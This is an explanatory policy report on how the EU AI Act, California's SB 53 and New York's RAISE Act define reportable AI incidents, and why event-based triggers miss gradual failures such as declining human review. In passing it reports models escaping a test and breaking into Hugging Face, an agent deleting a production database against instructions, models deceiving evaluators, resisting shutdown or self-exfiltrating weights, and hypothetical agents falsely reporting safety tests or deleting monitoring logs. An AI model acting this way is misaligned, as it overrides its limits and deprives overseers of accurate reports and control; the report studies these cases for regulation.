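# Event-based incident triggers in AI regulation and the gradual failures they miss

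## What is an incident trigger, and when is a failure gradual?

An incident trigger is a legal definition of an event that must be reported. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had such triggers, and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now have them too. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Both laws focus on events that happen at a particular time. A gradual failure is a harmful change that happens in small steps, none of which would count as an incident alone, so it can happen without ever triggering a report.

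Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. One night the agent finds an open network connection and breaks into another firm's servers. By morning the victim has logs of what hour the agent got in and which files it copied.

In the other case, a developer uses thousands of agents to write and change its own software. Staff read half of the changes in January, fewer in the spring, and a tenth by December, because the agents produce more each month and the reviewers seldom find a mistake. Nobody decides to stop checking, but at some point the staff no longer know the code well enough to correct a serious error, and no one could say which day that happened.

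### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger has to specify who must report, which events count, how severe they must be, how soon the report is due and who receives it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that most of these points varied considerably.

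The duty to report an incident usually falls on an organisation. American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). With AI it is harder to decide who should have to report, because the company that sees the event may never see the harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI incidents against a set of reporting criteria and concluded that developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to pass it on.

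Legislators can define the triggering event by its outcome (such as a death), by what the system did, or by a breach of procedure, or they can list the types of event that must be reported. Wei and Heim leave open which approach suits AI. A severity threshold then screens out trivial cases. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to financial firms, sets numerical thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption.

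A deadline needs a starting point, such as the company's discovery of the event. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later. The AI Act already allows this approach.

Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator, but voluntary reports often go to another body. For example, American pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the FAA may not use those reports to punish anyone. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975.

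The break-in supplies something for every part of a trigger. The decline in review leaves most of them empty:

| Part of the trigger | Break-in on one night | Falling share of reviewed work |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company testing the agent | The developer |
| What event | Unauthorised entry to another firm's servers | None; each month looks much like the last |
| How severe | Files copied, cost of repair | No damage so far |
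| How fast | A set time after discovery | No moment to count from |
| Who receives it | The authority named in the law | The same authority, with nothing to receive |

### Why legislators choose events

An event has a date, so a deadline can run from it and a court can tell whether a report came late. It also leaves evidence, in logs or medical records, that a regulator can use to prove that it happened and that the company knew. Once both can be proved, the law can fine a company that fails to report. Event triggers also create little work, because a company with nothing to report files nothing and the authority does not have to read monthly figures from every firm in the industry.

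There is some evidence that such duties change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Under these laws, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because the prospect of having to report breaches made companies less careless. Several states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

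Vague reporting duties work worse. When the American road safety regulator failed to make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that defects existed or sent confusing answers. One of them later recalled cars for the same faults it had said were unrelated to safety. Setting the threshold very low doesn't solve the problem either, because reports of little use can overwhelm an authority.

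The case for using clear, severe, datable events as triggers is therefore strong, and any rule for slower harms has to answer it. But in the encryption episode, companies reported only what the definition named, so a regulator whose definition names only events should not expect to hear about anything else.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose recommendations many governments draw on, has tried to give these terms common meanings. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve "AI incident" for actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

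- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An "AI hazard" is something that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Each term has a "serious" version that covers more severe harm, such as a death. The definition of a serious incident follows the one then proposed for the AI Act.

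A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD scheme classifies near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim count them as incidents, so a reader of any statute has to check whether its definition of "incident" includes them. The definition affects how many warnings a regulator receives. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow similar ratios, but a rule limited to severe harm would probably miss most of the warnings.

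A near-miss rule would still apply only to events, such as a firewall stopping an agent at the last moment. It would not cover a developer whose staff review less each month, because that decline involves no near miss to report.

The OECD wording is broader because both definitions cover an "event, circumstance or series of events". Perset and Aranda explain that they chose the phrase for serious incidents because smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. A falling rate of review is arguably a "circumstance" that could plausibly lead to harm, which would make it a hazard. However, the OECD paper creates no duty to report, and each jurisdiction decides how much of its vocabulary to use.

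### Three forms of gradual failure

Gradual failures differ in what someone would have to measure in order to notice them.

**Sub-threshold events that add up.** A sub-threshold event resembles a reportable incident but is too minor to meet the definition. Such events can accumulate quickly. Users of the chatbot Grok, for example, created sexualised images of people without their consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a severity scale that runs to 5, while escalation in their framework starts at 4. An assessor who rates each image separately would therefore escalate none of them. To see the harm, the assessor has to group the images by their common cause and judge them together.

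**Steady drift in a measured quantity.** Individual events may look normal while their rate changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI help had dropped by 6% three months after their clinics introduced AI support. No single missed tumour would reveal this, since doctors missed some before. Detecting the drop requires an earlier measurement for comparison. This is one study, and the report calls research on the wider question nascent. The invented case of the declining reviews is another example of drift. Drift can also occur in the AI system itself. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven warning indicators. One is a gradual weakening, over successive deployments, of a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers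 intend.

Gomez and colleagues use the term **standing conditions** for ongoing, low-severity harm spread across a large population, with no clear start, end or single incident. Their main example comes from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A standing condition may not be getting worse, so comparing it with last year may reveal nothing. The level of harm matters, as does whether anyone has decided what level is tolerable. However, OpenAI's figure counts people who show signs of a crisis, whatever the cause, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

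The forms overlap in practice. Gomez and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, which found severe potential for "disempowerment" of the user in fewer than one in a thousand. This is both a standing condition and a drift, because the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

### Sudden-onset and slow-onset disasters

Disaster policy has a similar difficulty with gradual damage. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Definition* of a disaster separates sudden-onset disasters, such as earthquakes and chemical explosions, from slow-onset disasters that emerge gradually, such as drought and sea-level rise. American federal aid suits the sudden kind. It depends on a presidential declaration and may cover only damage from a defined "incident period" or preparations for the incident. According to the Congressional Research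 Service's *Climate Change, Slow-Onset Disasters, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2022), damage from erosion or recurrent flooding may not fit such a period, a single flood in a series may fall below the threshold, and a governor may struggle to tell when to apply. In December 2016, the Alaskan village of Newtok requested a declaration for flooding, erosion and thawing permafrost "beginning on January 1, 2006, and continuing". The government refused, although the erosion and thaw were expected to destroy the village within three years, according to Alaska Public Media's *Obama denies Newtok's request for disaster declaration* (2017). FEMA's *Preliminary Damage Assessment Report* (2020) lists zero affected homes and an estimated $0.00 in aid to residents, because the agency could not tie the damage to a specific incident.

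Disaster declarations are an imperfect parallel because they release public money, which makes caution about vague claims understandable. An incident trigger releases only information, and a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken grant.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Expert definitions vary, mostly over how severe the loss must be. The Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the leading definitions and argue that small losses of control have already happened under the Code's wording. In one case, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after the user had told it to change nothing.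 That case would not meet the much higher threshold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

The definitions also differ in how well they cover gradual failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control weakens. Its chapter on the subject covers the active kind and mentions the passive kind only in a footnote. Stix and colleagues, who sorted scenarios by estimated economic damage, also use a footnote to exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain. Both decisions are defensible, since a dramatic takeover is easier to describe and its economic damage is easier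 to estimate. But as a result, both works give the least attention to the cases that an incident trigger is most likely to miss.

The Institute for Security and Technology takes the opposite view, that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026) on its research, co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that a gradual erosion of human oversight is "already happening". The first examples in the *Q&A* are models in research settings that deceive evaluators or alter code to avoid shutdown. These acts are worrying, but each is a separate event in a laboratory. Evidence of erosion would have to show less oversight at a later time than at an earlier one.

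## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. Under Article 3(49), the term covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
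- (c) someone breaches obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Lawyers call each of these results a limb of the definition. An event that leads to none of them is not a serious incident, so the definition excludes near misses. It is also narrower than the OECD's definition, which includes circumstances and series of events. The Act covers only an incident or a malfunctioning, and it does not define "incident".

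The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the most complete guide to interpreting the reporting rules. It concerns systems the Act classes as high-risk. This category covers AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

### The four harms

In the Commission's draft, harm to health covers life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. It also covers psychological disease serious enough to stop a person from carrying on significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. A severe mental breakdown could therefore qualify if the AI system caused it.

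The infrastructure criterion is probably the hardest to meet, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include contaminated water, essential records that nobody can reliably restore, and the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ended the next morning would probably not count, although a death during it could count under the health criterion.

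The fundamental-rights clause doesn't include the word "serious", so read literally, it would make a single breach of a privacy or equality rule reportable. The Commission proposes limiting it to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). It reasons that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. Its examples of reportable infringements involve a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

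The Commission considers damage to property serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. For environmental damage, the draft borrows tests from existing EU directives, including how long the damage lasts and what condition the site was in beforehand.

Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This limit applies to medical devices, and the Commission expects it to apply to AI in energy and water supply and to some financial uses. If an AI medical device misreads a scan and the patient dies, the manufacturer therefore reports the death under medical device law rather than Article 73.

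### Malfunctions, drops in accuracy and indirect causes

In the Commission's draft, a system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, unexpected behaviour, temporary downtime and "significant drops in accuracy".

That last example brings a gradual failure partly within the definition, because the documented performance can serve as a baseline. Suppose a provider documents a screening tool as 95% accurate, and its accuracy slips to 85% over two years as the patient population changes. The tool has malfunctioned in the Commission's sense, even though the malfunction has no specific date. But the provider has nothing to report until the malfunction leads to one of the four harms. The draft confirms that the Act contains no duty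 to report an incident that is not serious.

The words "directly or indirectly" widen the range of causal links that count. The Commission's basic test is whether the harm would have happened without the incident or malfunction, and the causal chain can include a human decision. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed. The fact that a person made the final choice does not exempt the provider from reporting. The provider must report even without proof of a causal link if there is a reasonable likelihood of one.

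The Commission would limit this to systems that people use as intended or misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would exclude harm from users' unexpected errors.

Even this broad test is hard to apply to the doctors who became worse at finding tumours without AI help. The AI may have contributed to their decline, but it could still have worked exactly as its provider promised. There would then be no malfunction, and a slow loss of skill is hard to identify as an "incident".

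### Two reporting tracks

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop the systems or have them developed and market them under their own name, to report incidents. They report to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours.

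The provider must investigate its own incident, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation.

Article 55(1)(c) applies to a different group, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Providers must track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

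The Act does not give these model providers a reporting deadline in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and the Code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that an official European standard would. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 55, and the European Commission has a procedure for them to explain how they intend to comply.

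| Result | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Systemic-risk models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, breach of rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

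These deadlines are maximums. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Under the Code, reasonable suspicion can also be enough to require a report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that a company reasonably suspects of having disrupted critical infrastructure.

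The first report can be incomplete on both tracks. Providers of high-risk systems may finish it later. Signatories of the Code must update their reports regularly and keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The five-day deadline is the Code's main addition for loss of control. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists it alongside the two-day deadline for infrastructure. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a breach that harms nobody may not meet the statutory definition. The Code specifically includes the exfiltration of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company's control, and the Code covers it whether a thief or the model itself does the copying. A thief could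 run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer might be unable to shut down a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

The Code thus makes one form of lost control reportable on a short deadline, but that form is still an event with a date. The Code also cannot amend the Act, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that stolen weights alone lead to none of the four harms. A regulator might answer that the theft seriously harms property.

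The Commission has produced a reporting template for each track. The template for systemic-risk models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay reporting.

### What has applied since 2 August 2026

The reporting duty for models, in Article 55(1)(c), came first and has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers during the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A provider that fails to report a serious incident now risks a penalty.

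Article 73 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed much of the high-risk regime. The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter.

Yet Article 73 binds only providers of "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The deployer's duty to inform the provider has also been postponed. Article 73 is therefore in force but, on the most natural reading, binds almost nobody until December 2027. A regulator might argue that Article 6 can already be used to identify high-risk systems,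 but a company facing a fine would have a strong counterargument.

Even after that date, under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their designs change significantly. If a company has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

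This exemption can cover gradual failures. A credit scoring system whose design stays the same can become less accurate because the economy changes. Its provider would then have no duty under Article 73 to report the resulting harm, however large it became.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure. Reports about AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines will usually go to the AI Office too. In both cases, the Office must pass the information to a national authority. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent reporting requirements into separate product rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

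Article 73 required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft appeared on 26 September 2025, and the consultation closed on 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. The draft's narrow reading of the rights limb and its broad reading of "malfunction" are therefore provisional, and the EU's courts could reject either.

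### Does the definition reach a model under test?

Article 55(1)(c) requires model providers to report "serious incidents", but Article 3(49) defines that term for an AI system. The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network (such as one of OpenAI's GPT models), from a system that people can use (such as ChatGPT). The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that the definition relates only to systems. For models, it refers companies to the Code and to separate guidelines, but neither can change the wording of the Act.

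In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that other legal experts also questioned how far the EU's powers extend as more test models reached real companies' systems.

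There is a good argument that an agent under test is already an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A file of model weights does nothing by itself, but once engineers connect the model to software tools and a network, it can act on a virtual environment, even if no customer has used it. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, also refers to serious incidents that result from a model's "development or use". And Article 55(1)(c) would achieve very little if it did not cover models, since the whole article concerns model providers.

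The main counterargument comes from the Act's exclusions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that the testing exclusion covers an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, and that a recital cannot override an article. The testing exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape onto the internet may not count as such testing.

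The case for reporting is strongest when the model harms someone outside the company, as Hugging Face's experience shows, and much weaker when the problem stays within the company. A model that repeatedly evades its developer's checks during internal use may be a better sign of declining control than a single break-in. But even if a court decided that such a model was a system, the developer would not have to report the evasions unless it found one of the four harms.

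### Which limb comes closest to a gradual harm?

Any of the four harms can develop slowly. For example, an AI system might corrupt a few entries in a civil registry each day until nobody could reconstruct the original. That could meet the infrastructure limb, which the Commission reads as including the permanent loss of essential records. But the limb requires the disruption to be irreversible, so the report would come too late to prevent the damage.

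The environmental criterion allows comparison over time, because the Commission's draft takes account of the site's earlier condition. For harm to health, the draft advises assessors to consider scale and scope when judging seriousness. Both criteria still require showing that an AI system probably caused the harm. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania would not show that ChatGPT probably caused those signs.

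The fundamental-rights part of the definition comes closest to covering gradual failures, because discrimination can be a pattern rather than a single event. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system decides which areas lose electricity during a shortage and systematically cuts off low-income districts. In another, a system that schedules the replacement of water pipes delays work in neighbourhoods with particular ethnic populations. A single power cut or late repair can't show discrimination, so an investigator has to compare rates between groups, much as someone looking for drift has to compare rates over time.

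The Act also has a separate concept of "widespread infringement", which covers breaches of EU law that have harmed, or are likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission includes the functioning of democratic institutions among those interests. But under the Commission's draft, a widespread infringement would also have to qualify as a serious incident, so the concept would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to two without making any additional harm reportable.

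The rights limb is difficult to apply to a developer's own data, even in an ordinary discrimination case. A company that sells a hiring tool may have every score but not know the applicants' ethnicity or whom the employers hired. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The Omnibus now allows companies to process such data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it afterwards. The new rule expressly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. Companies will have that duty for high-risk systems once the postponed part of the Act applies.

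The deadline is also hard to apply because it runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Commission gives no figure for "a large scale", so a provider watching a disparity grow cannot tell when it becomes reportable. A provider that never compares the groups may never become aware of the disparity.

Data about the developer's internal operations present a more basic problem. Suppose a company records that its staff review a smaller share of AI-written code each month, or that its AI agents ignore more instructions than last year. These figures could show that people are losing control, but they do not show that anyone has suffered discrimination or lost their privacy. No EU rule on fundamental rights sets a minimum share of code that a company must review.

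Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that if oversight of a hiring tool declined far enough, the failure might breach an obligation under limb (c). The Commission's narrow reading would still require a significant, large-scale interference with people's rights. Article 14 is also among the postponed provisions, and the Act does not list writing a company's own software as a high-risk use.

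## What must be reported in California, New York and elsewhere?

SB 53 defines its reportable event for AI models, so a developer in California cannot argue, as one in the EU might, that a model under test is not yet a system. Each report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the duty to report clearly covers models that no customer has used. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

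SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could fail to report an incident without risking that penalty.

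### The four alternatives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 22757.11 to the state's Business and Professions Code. Under subdivision (d), any of these is a critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
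- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that limit which cases count.

The triggers for weights and for loss of control both require physical harm to a person, though a single minor injury is enough. Financial loss does not count, however large. If an agent escaped its developer's control and took $900 million from bank accounts, but nobody was injured and the agent had not deceived its developer, the company would probably have nothing to report. The word "bodily" probably also excludes most psychological harm, which the European Commission's draft guidance includes.

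California and the EU differ most clearly on stolen model weights. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report the exfiltration of weights within five days, whether or not anyone is harmed. In California, the theft of even the most capable model's weights need not be reported unless it leads to an injury. The duty to report then begins only when the developer discovers that the theft led to the injury, which could be months after the theft.

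SB 53 defines the same term again in section 1107 of the Labor Code, as part of its whistleblower rules, where the definition helps determine which employees the law protects. This second definition includes weight thefts that lead only to property damage and covers foundation models below the computing threshold, but it does not add to what a company must report.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or require the loss to be sudden. If a developer's staff gradually lost the ability to correct software written by AI agents, and a faulty update then injured a hospital patient, a regulator could argue that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury. Under that reading, the developer would have to report it, but only after the injury. The report would also need a date, and the obvious one would be the day of the injury.

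### What makes a risk catastrophic

The other two alternatives depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion suffers damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

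- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. It also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

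The most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm passes one of the two figures. If a terrorist used a model's advice to release a pathogen and 30 people fell seriously ill, the developer would probably not have to report it. A regulator might argue that the risk had partly materialised, because the wording requires "harm" without repeating the figures. The text allows that argument, but a developer facing a penalty would have the stronger case.

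The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes three of the four alternatives as requiring that injury or death has already occurred. This is almost right, but property damage above $1 billion would satisfy the catastrophe alternative even if nobody was injured.

The words "a single incident" prevent a regulator from adding up separate harms. Suppose agents built on one model, acting without human oversight, commit 60 unrelated thefts of $20 million each over a year. The thefts total $1.2 billion, but none comes near the threshold.

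SB 53 does not define "incident", and it directs courts to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes. A regulator could therefore argue that a coordinated attack on 60 banks in one night is a single incident, and might be able to argue the same about one software fault that affects 60 customers. The argument weakens as the harms spread over time and have less in common.

### Deception without harm

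Only the deception alternative can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The model must deceive its own developer, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction or deceives only a customer or a stranger does not qualify. The model must also use the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that deletes the log entries its monitoring software reads would be a clear example. If the agent merely produced an inaccurate log, the developer could argue that the inaccuracy was a mistake.

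The definition exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often build tests that give a model an opportunity to deceive them, and a duty to report every positive result would discourage such testing. But the exemption does not cover all testing. It would probably not apply if a model unexpectedly deceived the monitoring software during a test of its hacking skills, because the developer did not design that test to elicit deception.

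The hardest condition to apply is that the deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no figure for a material increase and no baseline to measure it against. The answer could differ depending on whether the model is compared with its predecessor or with the developer's pre-release risk assessment. The developer would also make this comparison itself, using evidence that nobody outside the company has.

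This condition includes the "single incident" requirement, because the increased risk must be a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Suppose a developer's coding agents falsely report that they have run safety tests. They do this in one task in 10,000 in January and in one task in 100 by December. A single false report on a routine task would hardly demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk, but the December rate might.

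The definition does not require the developer to judge each act separately. It refers to a model that uses "deceptive techniques", in the plural, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the whole pattern is reportable. The developer could answer that false reports about routine tasks do not make a disaster with 50 victims more likely. This provision is the closest SB 53's incident trigger comes to covering a gradual failure, but it would not cover a developer whose staff review less code each month, because no model has deceived anyone.

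### How the harm requirement entered the bill

SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Earlier versions of SB 53 required less harm for an incident to be reportable than the final law does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis, lists the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One limited some types of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* traces the changes to discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies and advocacy groups.

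Summaries from the summer of 2025 can be out of date. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill that set a threshold of more than 100 deaths and had developers report to the Attorney General. The enacted law lowered the figure to 50 people and changed who receives the reports.

A duty to report every theft of frontier model weights would be at least as clear as the present rule, which counts a theft only after an injury and requires the developer to trace the injury back to the theft. An injury is much easier to prove than an increase in risk, which is a reason to require harm in general but does not explain why the rule requires it for stolen weights.

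### Deadlines and recipients in California

Under Section 22757.13 (reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. When someone is in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

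SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, which limits its use as a warning. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and threatens to use them against a hospital the next day. Nobody has been injured yet, so the theft does not meet the definition and, on a literal reading, neither deadline applies. The company would probably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

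The law does not specify how certain a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident. In the EU, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report under Article 73. A developer in California could try to delay reporting until an investigation confirms that its model caused the injury.

A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but does not have to. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

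Members of the public may also report incidents. Cal OES's web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where they and frontier developers can submit reports confidentially. A victim or security researcher can therefore report an incident that the developer missed or decided not to report. The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

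### Why the reports stay confidential

Journalists and researchers cannot use the California Public Records Act to obtain critical safety incident reports, because the reports are exempt from it. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that publishing the reports could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. This concern is serious, because a report might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed.

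The exemption does not stop a company from publishing its own account. The Office and the Attorney General may also pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public will receive only anonymised totals in an annual report.

Because the definition is vague and reports are confidential, outsiders cannot see which kinds of deception developers treat as materially increasing catastrophic risk, or whether the Office agrees. Two companies could apply different standards for years without either knowing, and an outside researcher could not tell whether a year had few incidents or developers had read the definition narrowly.

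### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a broader trigger. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* says the earlier text required companies to disclose a known critical harm or an incident that showed an increased risk of such harm. The National Law Review's list of safety incidents includes theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". A collapse in human review of AI-written code might eventually have qualified as a failure of administrative controls, although nobody had settled when a decline became a "critical failure".

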